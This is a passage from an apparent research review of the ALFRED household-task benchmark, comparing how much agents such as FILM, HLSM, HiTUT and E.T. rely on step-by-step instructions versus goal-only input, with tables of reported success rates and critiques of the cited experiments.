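The goal is indispensable. The other two inputs hardly matter to the choice of what to do next: the changes are small, and five runs of the complete version in unseen rooms already varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For the third row, Blukis and colleagues' own explanation is that knowing the number of the current sub-goal, along with the state of the world, is often enough. That sounds a lot like a template. If an agent knows that the task is to put a clean pan on a table and that it has reached the third sub-goal,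 the next thing to do is turn on the tap, whatever the kitchen looks like. Blukis and colleagues gave HLSM no such list, and it seems to have learned something close to one from the demonstrations. (They never removed both inputs at once, so the comparison doesn't show that the goal and a counter would suffice.)

The agent still needs to know the state of the world to find the particular pan and tap, and the version in the fourth row still used the map for that. As with FILM, finding objects is much of the difficulty. Correct outlines and distances more than doubled HLSM's success in unseen rooms. Its exploration, which sends the agent to random places at the edge of the area it has seen, made almost no difference, raising the share of tasks completed from 18.1% to 18.3%. Blukis and colleagues list its failure to look inside cabinets as a weakness.

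Choosing sub-goals one by one can also introduce new errors. In one episode, HLSM chose to pick up a CD when the task called for an egg, and then mistook a vase for a CD. In unseen rooms, it completed 36.6% of the Examine in Light tasks and 34.8% of the Pick and Place tasks, but 4.4% of the stacking tasks and none of the heating tasks. Heating tasks have the longest fixed sequence of actions in ALFRED, so they require HLSM to predict the most steps. They also require it to open and close the most doors, and the scores don't distinguish errors in choosing sub-goals from errors in carrying them out.

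HLSM did somewhat worse than FILM. Blukis and colleagues report 20.27% for HLSM in the unseen test rooms, while later comparisons, including Qian and colleagues', give 16.29% for HLSM and 24.46% for FILM. The gap can't be attributed to the templates, because FILM also has a trained search policy. HLSM would have an advantage on tasks outside the seven types, because it can combine its sub-goals in any order and FILM can't. ALFRED has no such tasks, so the scores don't reflect this difference.

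## How much the step-by-step instructions add to success

The step-by-step instructions looked essential in 2020, when Shridhar and colleagues trained versions of their end-to-end baseline that each lacked part of the input. One version had the goal but not the steps, and it completed one of the 820 validation episodes in seen rooms. Another had the steps but not the goal, and it completed about 19.

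| Input to the 2020 baseline | Tasks, seen validation | Goal conditions, seen validation | Tasks, unseen test | Goal conditions, unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, no language | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Goal and steps, no images | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Images and goal | 0.1% | 6.5% | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| Images and steps | 2.3% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Images, goal and steps | 2.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

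The model completed about one more episode when it was given the goal as well as the steps. The goal alone was hardly better than no language, since even the version without language met some conditions by handling objects familiar from training. Shridhar and colleagues concluded that the goal wasn't enough to complete the tasks and that their model didn't seem to use it to plan sub-goals. That was true of their model, which had no map and no method for searching a room.

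In unseen rooms every version failed. The difference between 0.2% and 0.5% is four or five episodes out of 1,529, too few to tell whether the steps helped. The strongest baseline, with extra training to track its own progress, reached 0.4% there. (A table by Min and colleagues prints 3.9% for it, evidently a misplaced decimal point.)

### Agents tested both ways

HiTUT, an agent from the University of Michigan, was among the first to achieve much when given only the goal. Zhang and Chai introduced it in *Hierarchical Task Learning from Language Instructions with Unified Transformers and Self-Monitoring* (2021). They split each task into choosing the next sub-goal, walking, and handling objects, and trained one network for all three. HiTUT chooses each sub-goal based on the goal, the current image and the previous sub-goals. It uses the step-by-step instructions only for walking and handling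 objects.

The table compares HiTUT with other agents tested both with and without the step-by-step instructions. Among these, LGS-RPA (2022) searches around landmarks, and CAPEAM (2023) keeps a record of how objects have changed. The figures show the share of test tasks each agent completed, and most come from the comparison by Qian and colleagues.

| Agent | Seen, with steps | Seen, goal only | Unseen, with steps | Unseen, goal only | Loss in unseen rooms, in points |
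|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 baseline | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| HiTUT | 21.27% | 13.63% | 13.87% | 11.12% | 2.75 |
| FILM | 27.67% | 25.77% | 26.49% | 24.46% | 2.03 |
| LGS-RPA | 40.05% | 33.01% | 35.41% | 27.80% | 7.61 |
| Prompter | 51.17% | 47.95% | 45.32% | 41.53% | 3.79 |
| LLM-Planner, 100 examples | 18.20% | 15.33% | 16.42% | 13.41% | 3.01 |
| CAPEAM | 51.79% | 47.36% | 46.11% | 43.69% | 2.42 |
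| DISCO | 59.50% | 58.00% | 56.50% | 54.70% | 1.80 |
| ESCAPE | 65.09% | 61.24% | 60.79% | 56.04% | 4.75 |

Every agent did better with the step-by-step instructions, in both seen and unseen rooms. But in unseen rooms, most of the later agents lose only two to five points without them, and a better agent can make up for that loss. *DISCO*'s agent, given only the goal, beat CAPEAM by 8.6 points even though CAPEAM had the instructions. LGS-RPA loses the most without them, presumably because they name the landmarks it searches around.

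Without the step-by-step instructions, HiTUT lost 36% of its successes in seen rooms and 20% in unseen ones, so some models rely on the steps a good deal. Part of the loss may be an artefact, because Zhang and Chai trained the network with the steps and removed them only at test time. But HiTUT also keeps no map, and it navigates by predicting one move at a time, guided by the annotator's directions. It probably loses more in seen rooms because it could learn during training where a direction like "turn right and walk to the coffee machine" leads in those rooms.

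### What the steps change in a modular agent

FILM uses the step-by-step instructions only as extra text for its classifiers, and the agents in *Prompter*, *DISCO* and *ESCAPE* reuse FILM's language component. If the step-by-step instructions also helped these agents find objects, their successful episodes should be shorter with those instructions than without them.

One can check this by dividing the path-weighted success rate by the ordinary one, a ratio that Qian and colleagues call the efficiency factor. An agent whose successful episodes are all as short as the expert's gets 1. In unseen test rooms, the factor barely depends on the steps:

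- FILM: 0.40 with the steps and 0.40 without
- Prompter: 0.46 and 0.45
- DISCO: 0.65 and 0.65
- ESCAPE: 0.77 and 0.75

These agents take about as long to finish a task with directions to the objects as without them. The gain in success from the step-by-step instructions seems to come almost entirely from identifying the task more accurately, for example when a step specifies which table the goal refers to.

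This would also explain why the steps are worth more points to ESCAPE than to FILM. Let $r$ be the share of tasks whose type and objects the agent identifies correctly, and $e$ the share of those tasks that it then completes. Its success rate is roughly

$$S = r \times e$$

If the steps raise $r$ to $r'$ and leave $e$ unchanged, success rises by the factor $r'/r$, however well the agent carries out its plans. The factor is 1.09 for Prompter and 1.08 for both FILM and ESCAPE, although ESCAPE completes more than twice as many tasks as FILM. In the validation rooms, FILM's classifiers get everything right for about 80% of goals, so a factor of 1.08 would mean about 87% with the steps. This is only a rough model, and DISCO uses the same classifiers but its factor is only 1.03.

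The step-by-step instructions help more when the language component has been given few ALFRED examples. *LLM-Planner* has GPT-3 write the plan, giving it the nine of 100 training examples most similar to the task, and HLSM's vision and navigation carry the plan out. When GPT-3 planned only once, at the start, its plans for the unseen validation rooms matched the reference plan exactly 28.67% of the time without the instructions and 43.24% with them. The instructions add less to FILM because its classifiers have already learned from some 21,000 goals how annotators describe objects and tasks.

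Even so, these better plans raised success in the same rooms only from 11.10% to 14.26%. Most of the remaining difficulty was in carrying out the plans.

### How searching makes up for missing directions

LLM-Planner can also revise its plan when the agent gets stuck. GPT-3 rewrites the rest of the plan using a list of the objects the agent has seen so far. In one episode, the agent couldn't find a cup but had seen a cabinet, and the new plan was to look inside the cabinet.

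In unseen test rooms, replanning raised success from 11.58% to 13.41% when the agent had only the goal, and from 15.83% to 16.42% when it also had the step-by-step instructions. The advantage of having the instructions therefore fell from 4.25 percentage points to 3.01. In seen rooms, it fell from 4.82 points to 2.87. An agent that can revise its plan based on what it sees can thus make up for some of the information missing without the instructions.

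HiTUT recovers from failures in a simpler way. If it can't pick up a mug, for example, it goes back to the previous sub-goal of reaching the mug and tries a different series of moves. Allowing eight such retries raised its success in unseen validation rooms from 5.2% to 16.2%. Zhang and Chai note that an agent that retries this way has stopped following directions and started exploring, which usually takes more steps than the expert's route.

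ALFRED's limit of 1,000 actions leaves plenty of room for exploring, but the agent has to remember where it has been. When Qian and colleagues made ESCAPE build its map from the current image alone, its success in unseen validation rooms fell from 61.27% to 27.16%. That drop is about seven times as large as the one on the test set when ESCAPE works without the step-by-step instructions.

The quality of the agent's search seems to affect the gap less. Without its trained search network, FILM still has its map, and it completes 23.94% of unseen test tasks with the step-by-step instructions and 22.56% without them. This gap of 1.38 points is slightly smaller than the full version's. The network helps FILM somewhat in both settings, but it doesn't specifically make up for missing instructions.

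In ALFWorld, a text-only version of ALFRED, an agent needs hardly any information about the room. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that visits receptacles in a fixed order, based on frequencies in the training set, and checks only whether the target is there. The script solved every unseen game. It wouldn't work in ALFRED, because ALFWorld leaves out the hard parts of moving through a room and recognising objects, but its success confirms that checking one place after another can substitute for directions.

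### Perfect vision and perfect reading

Min and colleagues measured how much errors in each part of FILM reduce its success by replacing that part's output with correct information from the simulator. The goal was the only instruction FILM received, except in the second row.

| Version of FILM | Seen validation | Unseen validation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.63% | 20.10% |
| With the steps added | 25.24% | 20.61% |
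| With correct object outlines | 34.02% | 29.35% |
| With correct distances | 26.59% | 30.73% |
| With correct outlines and distances | 43.22% | 55.05% |
| With correct outlines, distances, task type and objects | 47.44% | 62.48% |

In the unseen rooms, the step-by-step instructions helped FILM complete four more of the 821 episodes, a gain of about half a percentage point. Giving it correct object outlines and distances raised its success rate by almost 35 points. Correct outlines alone added about 9 points and correct distances alone about 11, so the two together added far more than the sum of their separate gains. FILM needs both to put an object in the right place on its map, and an error in either can make the episode fail.

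With perfect vision, success rose another 7.4 points when Min and colleagues also gave the agent the correct values for its language classifiers. That is roughly the most the step-by-step instructions could add in an agent built like FILM, because they can only help the classifiers predict those values. An agent that used the instructions as directions could gain more.

Other agents had the same weakness. *OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that uses GPT-4 to plan and choose what to do next. With perfect vision, its success in unseen validation rooms rose from 35.91% to 59.43%. The strongest version without perfect vision completed 41.27% of unseen test tasks from the goal alone, though it was allowed more failed actions than FILM. HiTUT's bottleneck was walking. Replacing its moves with the expert's raised success in unseen validation rooms from 12.4% to 57.9%, whereas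 giving it the correct sub-goals raised success only to 14.0%.

In 2021, better vision and navigation could raise an ALFRED score much more than the step-by-step instructions could. This has changed as agents have improved. Giving ESCAPE correct object outlines now adds only 2.55 points to its score in unseen validation rooms, less than the step-by-step instructions add to its score on the test set.

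### How reliable a two-point gap is

The unseen validation set has only one kitchen, one living room, one bedroom and one bathroom, so a single hard-to-detect object can affect the scores. The kitchen sink looks very flat from a distance, and FILM's vision rarely detects it from there. FILM completed 33.63% of Clean and Place tasks with its trained search network, which sends it to look near the counter, and 14.16% without the network. On all other task types combined, it did slightly worse with the network than without. Because of this one sink, the cleaning tasks alone make the search network look much more useful than it is overall.

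The number of episodes also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. According to Zhang and Chai, the 821 episodes come from 255 demonstrations, and the 1,529 in the unseen test set come from 488. Episodes from the same demonstration start with the same objects in the same places and differ only in the annotator's wording. If a mug is hidden in a drawer, the agent may well fail every episode from that demonstration. This affects a comparison of the same agent with and without the steps less than a comparison between agents, because the hidden mug makes the task harder for both versions.

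Min and colleagues tested five versions of FILM's search network with and without the steps, and the results give some further support to its two-point gap on the test set. The steps helped every time, by between 1.44 and 2.48 points. On average, FILM completed 26.51% of unseen test tasks with the steps and 24.46% without. (The paper prints the second average as 24.87%, but that doesn't match its five results.) Min and colleagues varied only the search network, so the runs don't show how much the gap would change if they retrained the classifiers, which are the part that reads the steps.

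### ALFRED in 2026

In the comparison Qian and colleagues published in April 2026, ESCAPE had the highest success rates both with and without the steps. It used FILM's classifiers and seven templates, although Qian and colleagues acknowledge that newer language models might do better. The best earlier score in unseen test rooms was 57.82%, by ThinkBot, which used the steps.

Some new agents fall well short of this. In May, Gong and colleagues reported a success rate of 49.23% in seen test rooms for RePlan-Bot, which revises its plans as it goes. This is probably the result from the goal alone, because they describe it as the best score in a comparison that includes CAPEAM, which reached 51.79% with the step-by-step instructions. In October, Zhai and colleagues used the standard validation and test sets to evaluate an agent that runs on the language model DeepSeek-V3 and was not trained on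 ALFRED's demonstrations.

Other researchers now use ALFRED as a source of short household tasks. *AgentSpec*, published in June, includes a seven-task test in which the agent gets images and a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres, and can take at most 200 actions. With only seven tasks, each one accounts for 14 points of the score.

*RoboAgent* (2026) presents an agent trained on ALFRED's training set and tested mainly on ALFWorld and EB-ALFRED, the set of 300 tasks that Yang and colleagues used to test GPT-4o. Both benchmarks draw their test tasks from ALFRED's validation set.

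## What end-to-end models do with the step-by-step instructions

FILM and the agents that reuse its language component need the step-by-step instructions only to pick a task type and a few objects. An end-to-end model could use much more of the instructions, because every word, including "turn left" and "next to the toaster", is part of its input each time it chooses an action. But it has no separate language component whose output researchers could check, so they have tested whether such models use those words by changing the instructions and measuring the effect on the score.

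Akula, Gella and colleagues (2022), in *ALFRED-L*, ran the widest set of these tests. They covered six models:

- the 2020 baseline
- MOCA, a model from later in 2020 that predicts the action and the object in two separate branches
- E.T., the model that Pashevich, Schmid and Sun (2021) introduced in *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, which has every image since the start of the episode in its input
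- E.T. without the pretraining of its language part
- E.T. with extra, machine-labelled demonstrations
- HiTUT, which isn't strictly end-to-end because it chooses a sub-goal before it chooses actions

### Taking words away

In the first experiment, Akula and colleagues deleted all words for directions and places from the goal and the steps. By their count, these make up 81% of the words in ALFRED's instructions. An instruction to walk forward four steps, turn left for three and stop to the left of the toilet became "Walk turn stop toilet". The models were trained on the full text, and the shortened version was used only for testing.

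In the second experiment, each model was retrained from scratch on the unchanged goal, without the step-by-step instructions. The table shows the share of validation tasks each model completed, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Seen, full text | Seen, no direction words | Seen, no steps | Unseen, full text | Unseen, no direction words | Unseen, no steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 baseline | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
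| MOCA | 19.1% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| E.T. without pretraining | 26.2% | 17.9% | 25.8% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| E.T. | 31.5% | 20.3% | 31.1% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| E.T. with extra demonstrations | 44.7% | 35.2% | 44.1% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| HiTUT | 25.2% | 17.6% | 24.1% | 12.4% | 8.6% | 11.5% |

The largest relative loss from deleting direction words was 43%, for E.T. without pretraining in unseen rooms, where it fell from about 17 successful episodes to about 10. In seen rooms, where the figures are based on many more successes, E.T. lost about 35% and MOCA 20%. HiTUT, the only model with a fair number of successes in unseen rooms, lost 31%.

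Removing all the steps lowered performance much less, by at most 7% according to Akula and colleagues. Without images, the models completed no tasks. Akula and colleagues concluded that the models make poor use of the instructions and rely on shallow visual patterns instead.

Deleting some of the words does more harm than deleting all the steps, probably because only the second experiment included retraining. A model trained on whole sentences has never seen anything like "Walk turn stop toilet", and such unfamiliar input can make it perform worse even if it had no use for the missing words. So the first experiment probably exaggerates how much information a model gets from the direction words. The second shows how well a model can learn to do without the steps, but not whether it uses them when it has them.

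Akula and colleagues also tested single sub-goals, as Shridhar and colleagues had, using the version of E.T. with extra demonstrations. Walking hardly changed, though one would expect it to suffer most from the loss of direction words. The agent reached its destination 78.6% of the time in seen rooms, down from 80.0%, and 52.8% of the time in unseen rooms, up from 50.7%. Success at cleaning fell the most, from 91.2% to 74.3% in unseen rooms.

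The loss on whole tasks is larger than these small losses combined. For a Pick and Place task in seen rooms, multiplying the success rates of the four sub-goals gives a loss of about 5%, but the model's overall loss was 21%. Akula and colleagues found that most failed episodes ended with the agent trying to pick up or put down something when it should have been walking, and that this happened more often without the direction words. The sub-goal test partly hides such errors because it puts the agent back on the expert's path before each sub-goal.

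### Why the losses disagree

Other researchers found that the steps matter much more. The goal-only version of Shridhar and colleagues' 2020 baseline completed 0.1% of the tasks in seen validation rooms, compared with 3.6% for Akula and colleagues' version. When Zhang and Chai removed the steps, HiTUT lost 27% of its successes in seen validation rooms and 18% in unseen ones. Akula and colleagues measured losses of only 4% and 7% on the same episodes.

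The choice of evaluation set explains a little of this. HiTUT's loss in seen rooms was larger on the test set than on the validation set, so comparing figures across the two can mislead. But the choice of set can't explain different results on the same episodes.

The lack of retraining may better explain HiTUT's result, since Zhang and Chai removed the steps only at test time. A result for E.T. also suggests that retraining matters. *LACMA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that E.T. fell from 34.7% to 22.0% in seen rooms when the steps were removed at test time, a relative loss of 37%. With retraining, Akula and colleagues found a loss of about 1%.

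Retraining doesn't explain why the 2020 baseline's goal-only score was 0.1% in one paper and 3.6% in the other, because Shridhar and colleagues also trained their goal-only version without the steps. The gap, one episode against about 30, is too large to put down to chance, and neither paper explains it. The two groups may have started from different versions of the model. Akula and colleagues' 3.7% matches the version with extra training to track its progress, whereas Shridhar and colleagues removed the steps from the plain version, which scored 2.4%. It is unknown whether this difference matters.

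If retraining does explain the results for E.T. and HiTUT, these models learn to use the steps when they are trained with them, but they can also learn to manage without them. Similarly, Zhang and Chai found that HiTUT, given the correct history of a task, predicted the next action only 1–2% less accurately without language.

There is also direct evidence that wording affects what end-to-end models do. *Improving the Robustness to Variations of Objects and Instructions* (Shinoda, Takezawa and colleagues, 2021) used the several descriptions of each demonstration to test whether a model succeeds at the same sub-goal with every annotator's wording. In unseen rooms, MOCA reached the destination with all the wordings in 216 of 756 walks, with none of them in 233, and with only some of them in the other 307, or 41%.

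Neither a model that ignored the steps nor one that understood them well would behave like this, since the annotators were describing the same walk. Some descriptions may have been better than others, but MOCA also had mixed results on 25% of the objects it had to pick up, where there is less to describe. Shinoda and colleagues' own model first turns each instruction into a kind of sub-goal and an object, such as "pick up, knife", and it had mixed results on only 11% of the pick-ups. But it was worse than MOCA at walking, reaching 32% of its destinations in unseen rooms against MOCA's 50%.

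### Chores with the ending changed

Removing words tests whether a model needs them. Akula and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model would act on instructions that ask for something slightly different, so they made a three-part test set, ALFRED-L, from the 506 demonstrations in ALFRED's validation sets.

In one validation task, the agent has to walk to the dishwasher, pick up a knife, walk to the sink, wash the knife, turn back to the dishwasher and put the knife on a plate. The navigation-only version contains only the three instructions about moving. The version with one return step contains all six and adds a seventh, to walk back to the sink. In the version with several return steps, the agent then has to return to the dishwasher as well.

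There are 1,641 sets of instructions for navigation only, 1,219 with one return step and 466 with several. Akula and colleagues wrote the return steps themselves, with one wording for each, and dropped the ambiguous ones. They used words common in the training data, where "go back" occurs in about 1,455 instructions.

In navigation-only tasks, an agent succeeds if it stops within 1.25 metres (five moves) of the right place. In tasks with return steps, it must also complete the original chore.

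| Model | Seen: ALFRED | Navigation only | One return step | Several | Unseen: ALFRED | Navigation only | One return step | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 baseline | 3.7% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MOCA | 19.1% | 20.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E.T. without pretraining | 26.2% | 38.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 8.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
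| E.T. | 31.5% | 39.9% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| E.T. with extra demonstrations | 44.7% | 51.3% | 9.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 19.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| HiTUT | 25.2% | 35.6% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 12.4% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Success rises when the agent only has to walk and collapses when it has to walk back. In seen rooms, one return step cost E.T. 92% of its successes and MOCA 97%. (Akula and colleagues put the largest drop at 91%, which is slightly too low.)

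Akula and colleagues argue that the models learned the order of ALFRED tasks. In the training data, walking alternates with handling objects, and every demonstration ends with the agent handling something. A model that has learned this pattern predicts an object to handle after each walk and no more walking after the last object. This would explain why it ignores an extra destination, which ALFRED tasks never have.

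### How far the return steps support this

The higher score on the navigation-only test is weak evidence that the agent reads the step-by-step instructions. The test is easier because the agent doesn't have to mark or handle any object. An agent could also pass without noticing that instructions had been removed, because the score depends only on where it finishes. If it washed the knife and put it on the plate as usual, it would still finish in the right place. The goal sentence apparently still asks for the clean knife, since the published procedure for making these tests removes only step-by-step instructions.

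The return steps are more informative, but only in seen rooms. Suppose the version of E.T. with extra demonstrations understood the added instruction perfectly and was as good at this walk as at any other. It completes 44.7% of ordinary tasks in seen rooms and 80.0% of walks, so it should succeed about

$$0.447 \times 0.800 \approx 0.36$$

or 36% of the time. It managed 9.2%. In unseen rooms, the same calculation gives 6.5% × 50.7%, or about 3.3%, and it managed 2.3%. So in unseen rooms this model did nearly as well as could be expected of a perfect reader with the same skills, and most of the other models had almost no successes to lose. (The calculation is rough, partly because the return-step tests leave out about a quarter of the demonstrations.)

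Even in the few successes, the agent may not have gone back. When Akula and colleagues tightened the distance limit from 1.25 metres to 0.5, every model's score on the return steps fell to zero. They infer that the successes came from episodes in which the chore happened to end near the place the agent should return to. They may well be right, but half a metre is only two moves, and an agent that did turn round and walk back could miss by more. The paper doesn't give scores for navigation only at the same limit, which would have shown how strict it is.

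The order of the tasks is a plausible explanation for the collapse in seen rooms, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Akula and colleagues draw. In every training demonstration, the agent stops right after it last handles an object. A model could follow all six of the original instructions closely, then stop as it learned to in training, and get the same zero as a model that used none of the instructions. Counting how many agents moved at all after finishing the chore would help distinguish the two cases.

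Akula and colleagues didn't test agents that build maps. FILM would fail nearly all the return steps because its templates have no slot for walking somewhere after the object is in place.

### Synthetic demonstrations

The version of E.T. with extra demonstrations did best on the return steps, which Akula and colleagues take as a sign that more training data helps models use language. Pashevich and colleagues made the extra data by rerunning ALFRED's generator in the training rooms with the objects and the agent in new positions. This produced 44,996 demonstrations, about twice the number of training examples in ALFRED. The planner's sub-goals, such as "Goto Bed" or "Put Apple Table", serve as the instructions for these demonstrations in place of text written by people.

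Pashevich and colleagues used these labels in two ways. Before training the agent, they trained its language part to translate human instructions into labels, using only the original ALFRED data, and kept the learned weights. They also trained the agent on human and synthetic demonstrations together, with four of each in every batch.

| Training of E.T. | Seen validation | Unseen validation |
|---|---|---|
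| Human instructions only | 33.8% | 3.2% |
| With translation first | 37.6% | 3.8% |
| With synthetic demonstrations | 38.5% | 5.4% |
| With both | 46.6% | 7.3% |

Both methods help, and combining them helps more. Adding demonstrations eventually stops helping. With 22,000 demonstrations, the agent completed 38.3% of tasks in seen rooms and 5.5% in unseen rooms, practically the same as with all 44,996.

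It is less clear that the agent reads the instructions any better. With one return step in seen rooms, it completed 9.2% of tasks, against 2.6% for E.T. without the synthetic demonstrations. The gap is partly because it completes more tasks to begin with, though it also kept a larger share of its successes, 21% against 8%. But when Akula and colleagues deleted the direction words, its performance in seen rooms fell by 21%, against 35% for E.T. An agent that had learned to follow directions more closely should have lost more.

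The labels may explain why it didn't. "Goto Bed" names a kind of object but leaves out the route, the position and which bed, so half of each training batch taught the agent to act without directions.

Another experiment by Pashevich and colleagues shows how little E.T. gains from directions. They trained a version on labels alone, with no extra demonstrations, and used a translation model to convert human instructions into labels at test time. This removes directions such as left, right and "next to the toaster". The agent completed 35.2% of tasks in seen rooms and 3.6% in unseen rooms, slightly more than the 33.8% and 3.2% completed by the agent that had the full human text. For E.T., the useful part of the steps seems to be the list of sub-goals and objects, which an agent can mostly work out from the goal.

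Pashevich and colleagues write that all the synthetic demonstrations take place in the training rooms. Yang and colleagues disagree, writing that the original E.T. also trained on demonstrations from the unseen rooms, so they retrained it on ALFRED's own training set. If Yang and colleagues are right, the gains in unseen rooms come partly from training in those rooms. The return-step result in seen rooms would be less affected.

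A model can't learn from more demonstrations of the same seven task types that tasks may end in other ways. Gao and colleagues added new task types in DialFRED for this reason.

### Keeping track of the current instruction

To follow ten instructions in order, a model has to keep track of which one it has reached. *Are you doing what I say?* (Chiang, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) measured how well models do this. Both the 2020 baseline and MOCA use attention, which gives each word of the instructions a weight before each action. The dataset records which instruction each of the expert's actions belongs to, so one can check for each action whether the word with the most weight belongs to the right instruction.

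Let $v_t$ be the image at time $t$, $f(v_t)$ the instruction that the expert was carrying out, and $\alpha_{t,j}^{(k)}$ the model's weight for word $k$ of instruction $j$. The instruction that the model focuses on is

$$f_M(v_t) = \arg\max_j \max_k \alpha_{t,j}^{(k)}$$

and the boundary adherence score is the share of the $T$ actions for which the two agree:

$$B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(v_t) = f_M(v_t)\right]$$

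(Chiang and colleagues print the number of words in place of $T$, evidently by mistake, since the sum runs over images.) If a demonstration has 50 actions and the word with the most weight is in the right instruction for 30 of them, the score is 0.6.

The 2020 baseline scored 0.59 in seen rooms, where spreading the weight evenly would give 0.29. In unseen rooms it scored 0.35, barely above the 0.33 expected from even weights, so it mostly failed to track its position in the instructions there. MOCA scored 0.45 in seen rooms and 0.44 in unseen rooms. MOCA completes about five times as many tasks in seen rooms as the baseline despite its lower score there, which suggests that the score has little to do with task success.

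To improve it, Chiang and colleagues added a "program counter", named after the part of a computer's processor that holds the position of the next command. The counter $c$ starts at 0, and before each action the model adds a number between 0 and 1 to it. The model then multiplies each word's weight by

$$m = e^{-\lambda\,|p - c|}$$

where $p$ is the number of the instruction that the word belongs to, counting from 0, and $\lambda$ is a strictness that the model learns. With $\lambda = 2$ and the counter at 3, words in instruction 3 keep their full weight, while words in the instructions just before and after it keep 14%. In some versions, Chiang and colleagues also trained the counter directly, by penalising it for differing from the true position in the expert's demonstration.

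| Version of MOCA | Tasks, seen | Tasks, unseen | Score, seen | Score, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.2% | 3.8% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| With a counter | 16.6% | 1.7% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| With a counter trained on the true position | 19.5% | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| The same, with long instructions split up | 17.7% | 4.1% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| With the counter set to the correct instruction | 6.2% | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

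Chiang and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that better alignment between instructions and actions improves performance. Training the counter on the true position raised the adherence score from 0.45 to 0.78, but the agent completed only two or three more episodes out of 820. Its successful episodes did get somewhat shorter, and its path-weighted success rose from 13.6% to 14.7%.

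The strangest result is in the last row, where MOCA lost two thirds of its successes in seen rooms when the counter was always on the correct instruction. There are at least two possible reasons.

One is timing. The "correct" instruction comes from the expert's demonstration, and Chiang and colleagues don't explain how they determined it once the agent had left the expert's path. If the counter moved on after 20 actions because the expert had reached the sink by then, an agent that needed 25 would lose the sink instruction before getting there. A learned counter depends on the model's own state, so it can stay on that instruction until the agent arrives.

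The other is that the model needs the neighbouring instructions. "Walk to the counter" is easier to carry out if the model can also read that the next task is to pick up a knife. Chiang and colleagues found a hint of this when they used a second, gradient-based method to measure which words influenced the model's actions. The version with the correct counter scored only 0.74 in seen rooms by this measure, so words from other instructions were still affecting its actions. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the information in those words may be essential. But when they let a model with split-up instructions also read the instructions just before and after the current one, its success in seen rooms fell from 17.7% to 15.7%.

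*Look Wide and Interpret Twice* (Nguyen, Suganuma and Okatani, 2021) used a similar idea with good results, giving its agent one instruction at a time, along with the goal. The agent moves on to the next instruction only when it chooses an added action, "complete". This raised success from 2.8% to 12.9% in seen validation rooms and from 0.5% to 2.9% in unseen ones. The model encodes each instruction separately, so it can't use hints from the others. That makes timing the more likely explanation for MOCA's collapse, though the two models differ in many other ways.

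The gain could come from tracking progress rather than from closer reading. An agent that knows it is on its fourth instruction also knows roughly how far through the task it is, and for HLSM that was almost enough to choose the next sub-goal. Nguyen and colleagues' agent also improved more from a wider view than from better use of language. Having it translate each instruction into likely actions before looking at the images raised its success rate in seen rooms by another 6 points, to 18.9%. Replacing its single view with five, including views to the left and right, raised the rate to 33.7%.

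### New combinations of sub-goals

Two years before ALFRED-L, Corona, Fried and colleagues (2020), in *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following*, tried to build a model that could handle sub-goals in a new order. They split the 2020 baseline into eight networks, one for each kind of sub-goal. A separate controller reads the step-by-step instructions, divides them into stages and labels each stage with its kind of sub-goal, and the agent runs the matching networks in that order. The model isn't given the goal sentence, so it can't take its plan from it.

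The controller predicted the entire sequence of sub-goals correctly for 96% of the validation instructions. A fairly small network can therefore easily identify the types of sub-goals the steps describe and their order.

One experiment tested the model on new combinations of sub-goals by leaving one task type out of the training data and then testing on that type. The task types left out were Pick Two and Place and then Stack and Place, whose sub-goals also occur in other tasks but in a different order. The table gives success on single sub-goals, weighted by path length and averaged over going to places, picking up and putting down.

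| Task type left out of training | Single network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pick Two and Place, seen rooms | 29% | 37% |
| Pick Two and Place, unseen rooms | 13% | 24% |
| Stack and Place, seen rooms | 32% | 35% |
| Stack and Place, unseen rooms | 17% | 19% |

The eight networks were better at handling objects but no better at navigating. On the stacking tasks in seen rooms, for instance, the success rate for picking up objects rose from 15% to 27%, while the rate for reaching locations fell from 28% to 21%.

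On whole tasks, the advantage disappeared. In seen rooms, the single network completed 1.3% of the sub-goals for each of the new task types, and the eight networks completed 1.5%. In unseen rooms, neither completed any. On ordinary ALFRED tasks in seen rooms, the single network scored 10.9% and the eight networks 9.1%. Some of the drop on the new types is due to their difficulty, since the 2020 baseline completed under 1% of such tasks even after training on them.

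This result complicates the explanation that models fail on new tasks because they have memorised the old order. Corona and colleagues' controller took the order from the instructions, and the agent still failed because it couldn't reliably carry out one sub-goal after another. When an agent is this weak, reading the instructions better barely changes the score. The same controller with stronger networks would be worth testing on ALFRED-L, since in principle it could run its walking network once more at the end.

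### Training a model to depend on its instructions

LACMA, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to make E.T. pay attention to the steps through changes in training. Its first part compares the model's internal state at each moment with the instructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\exp(\langle z_t, w_{\text{pos}(t)}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{n}\exp(\langle z_t, w_n\rangle/\tau)}$$

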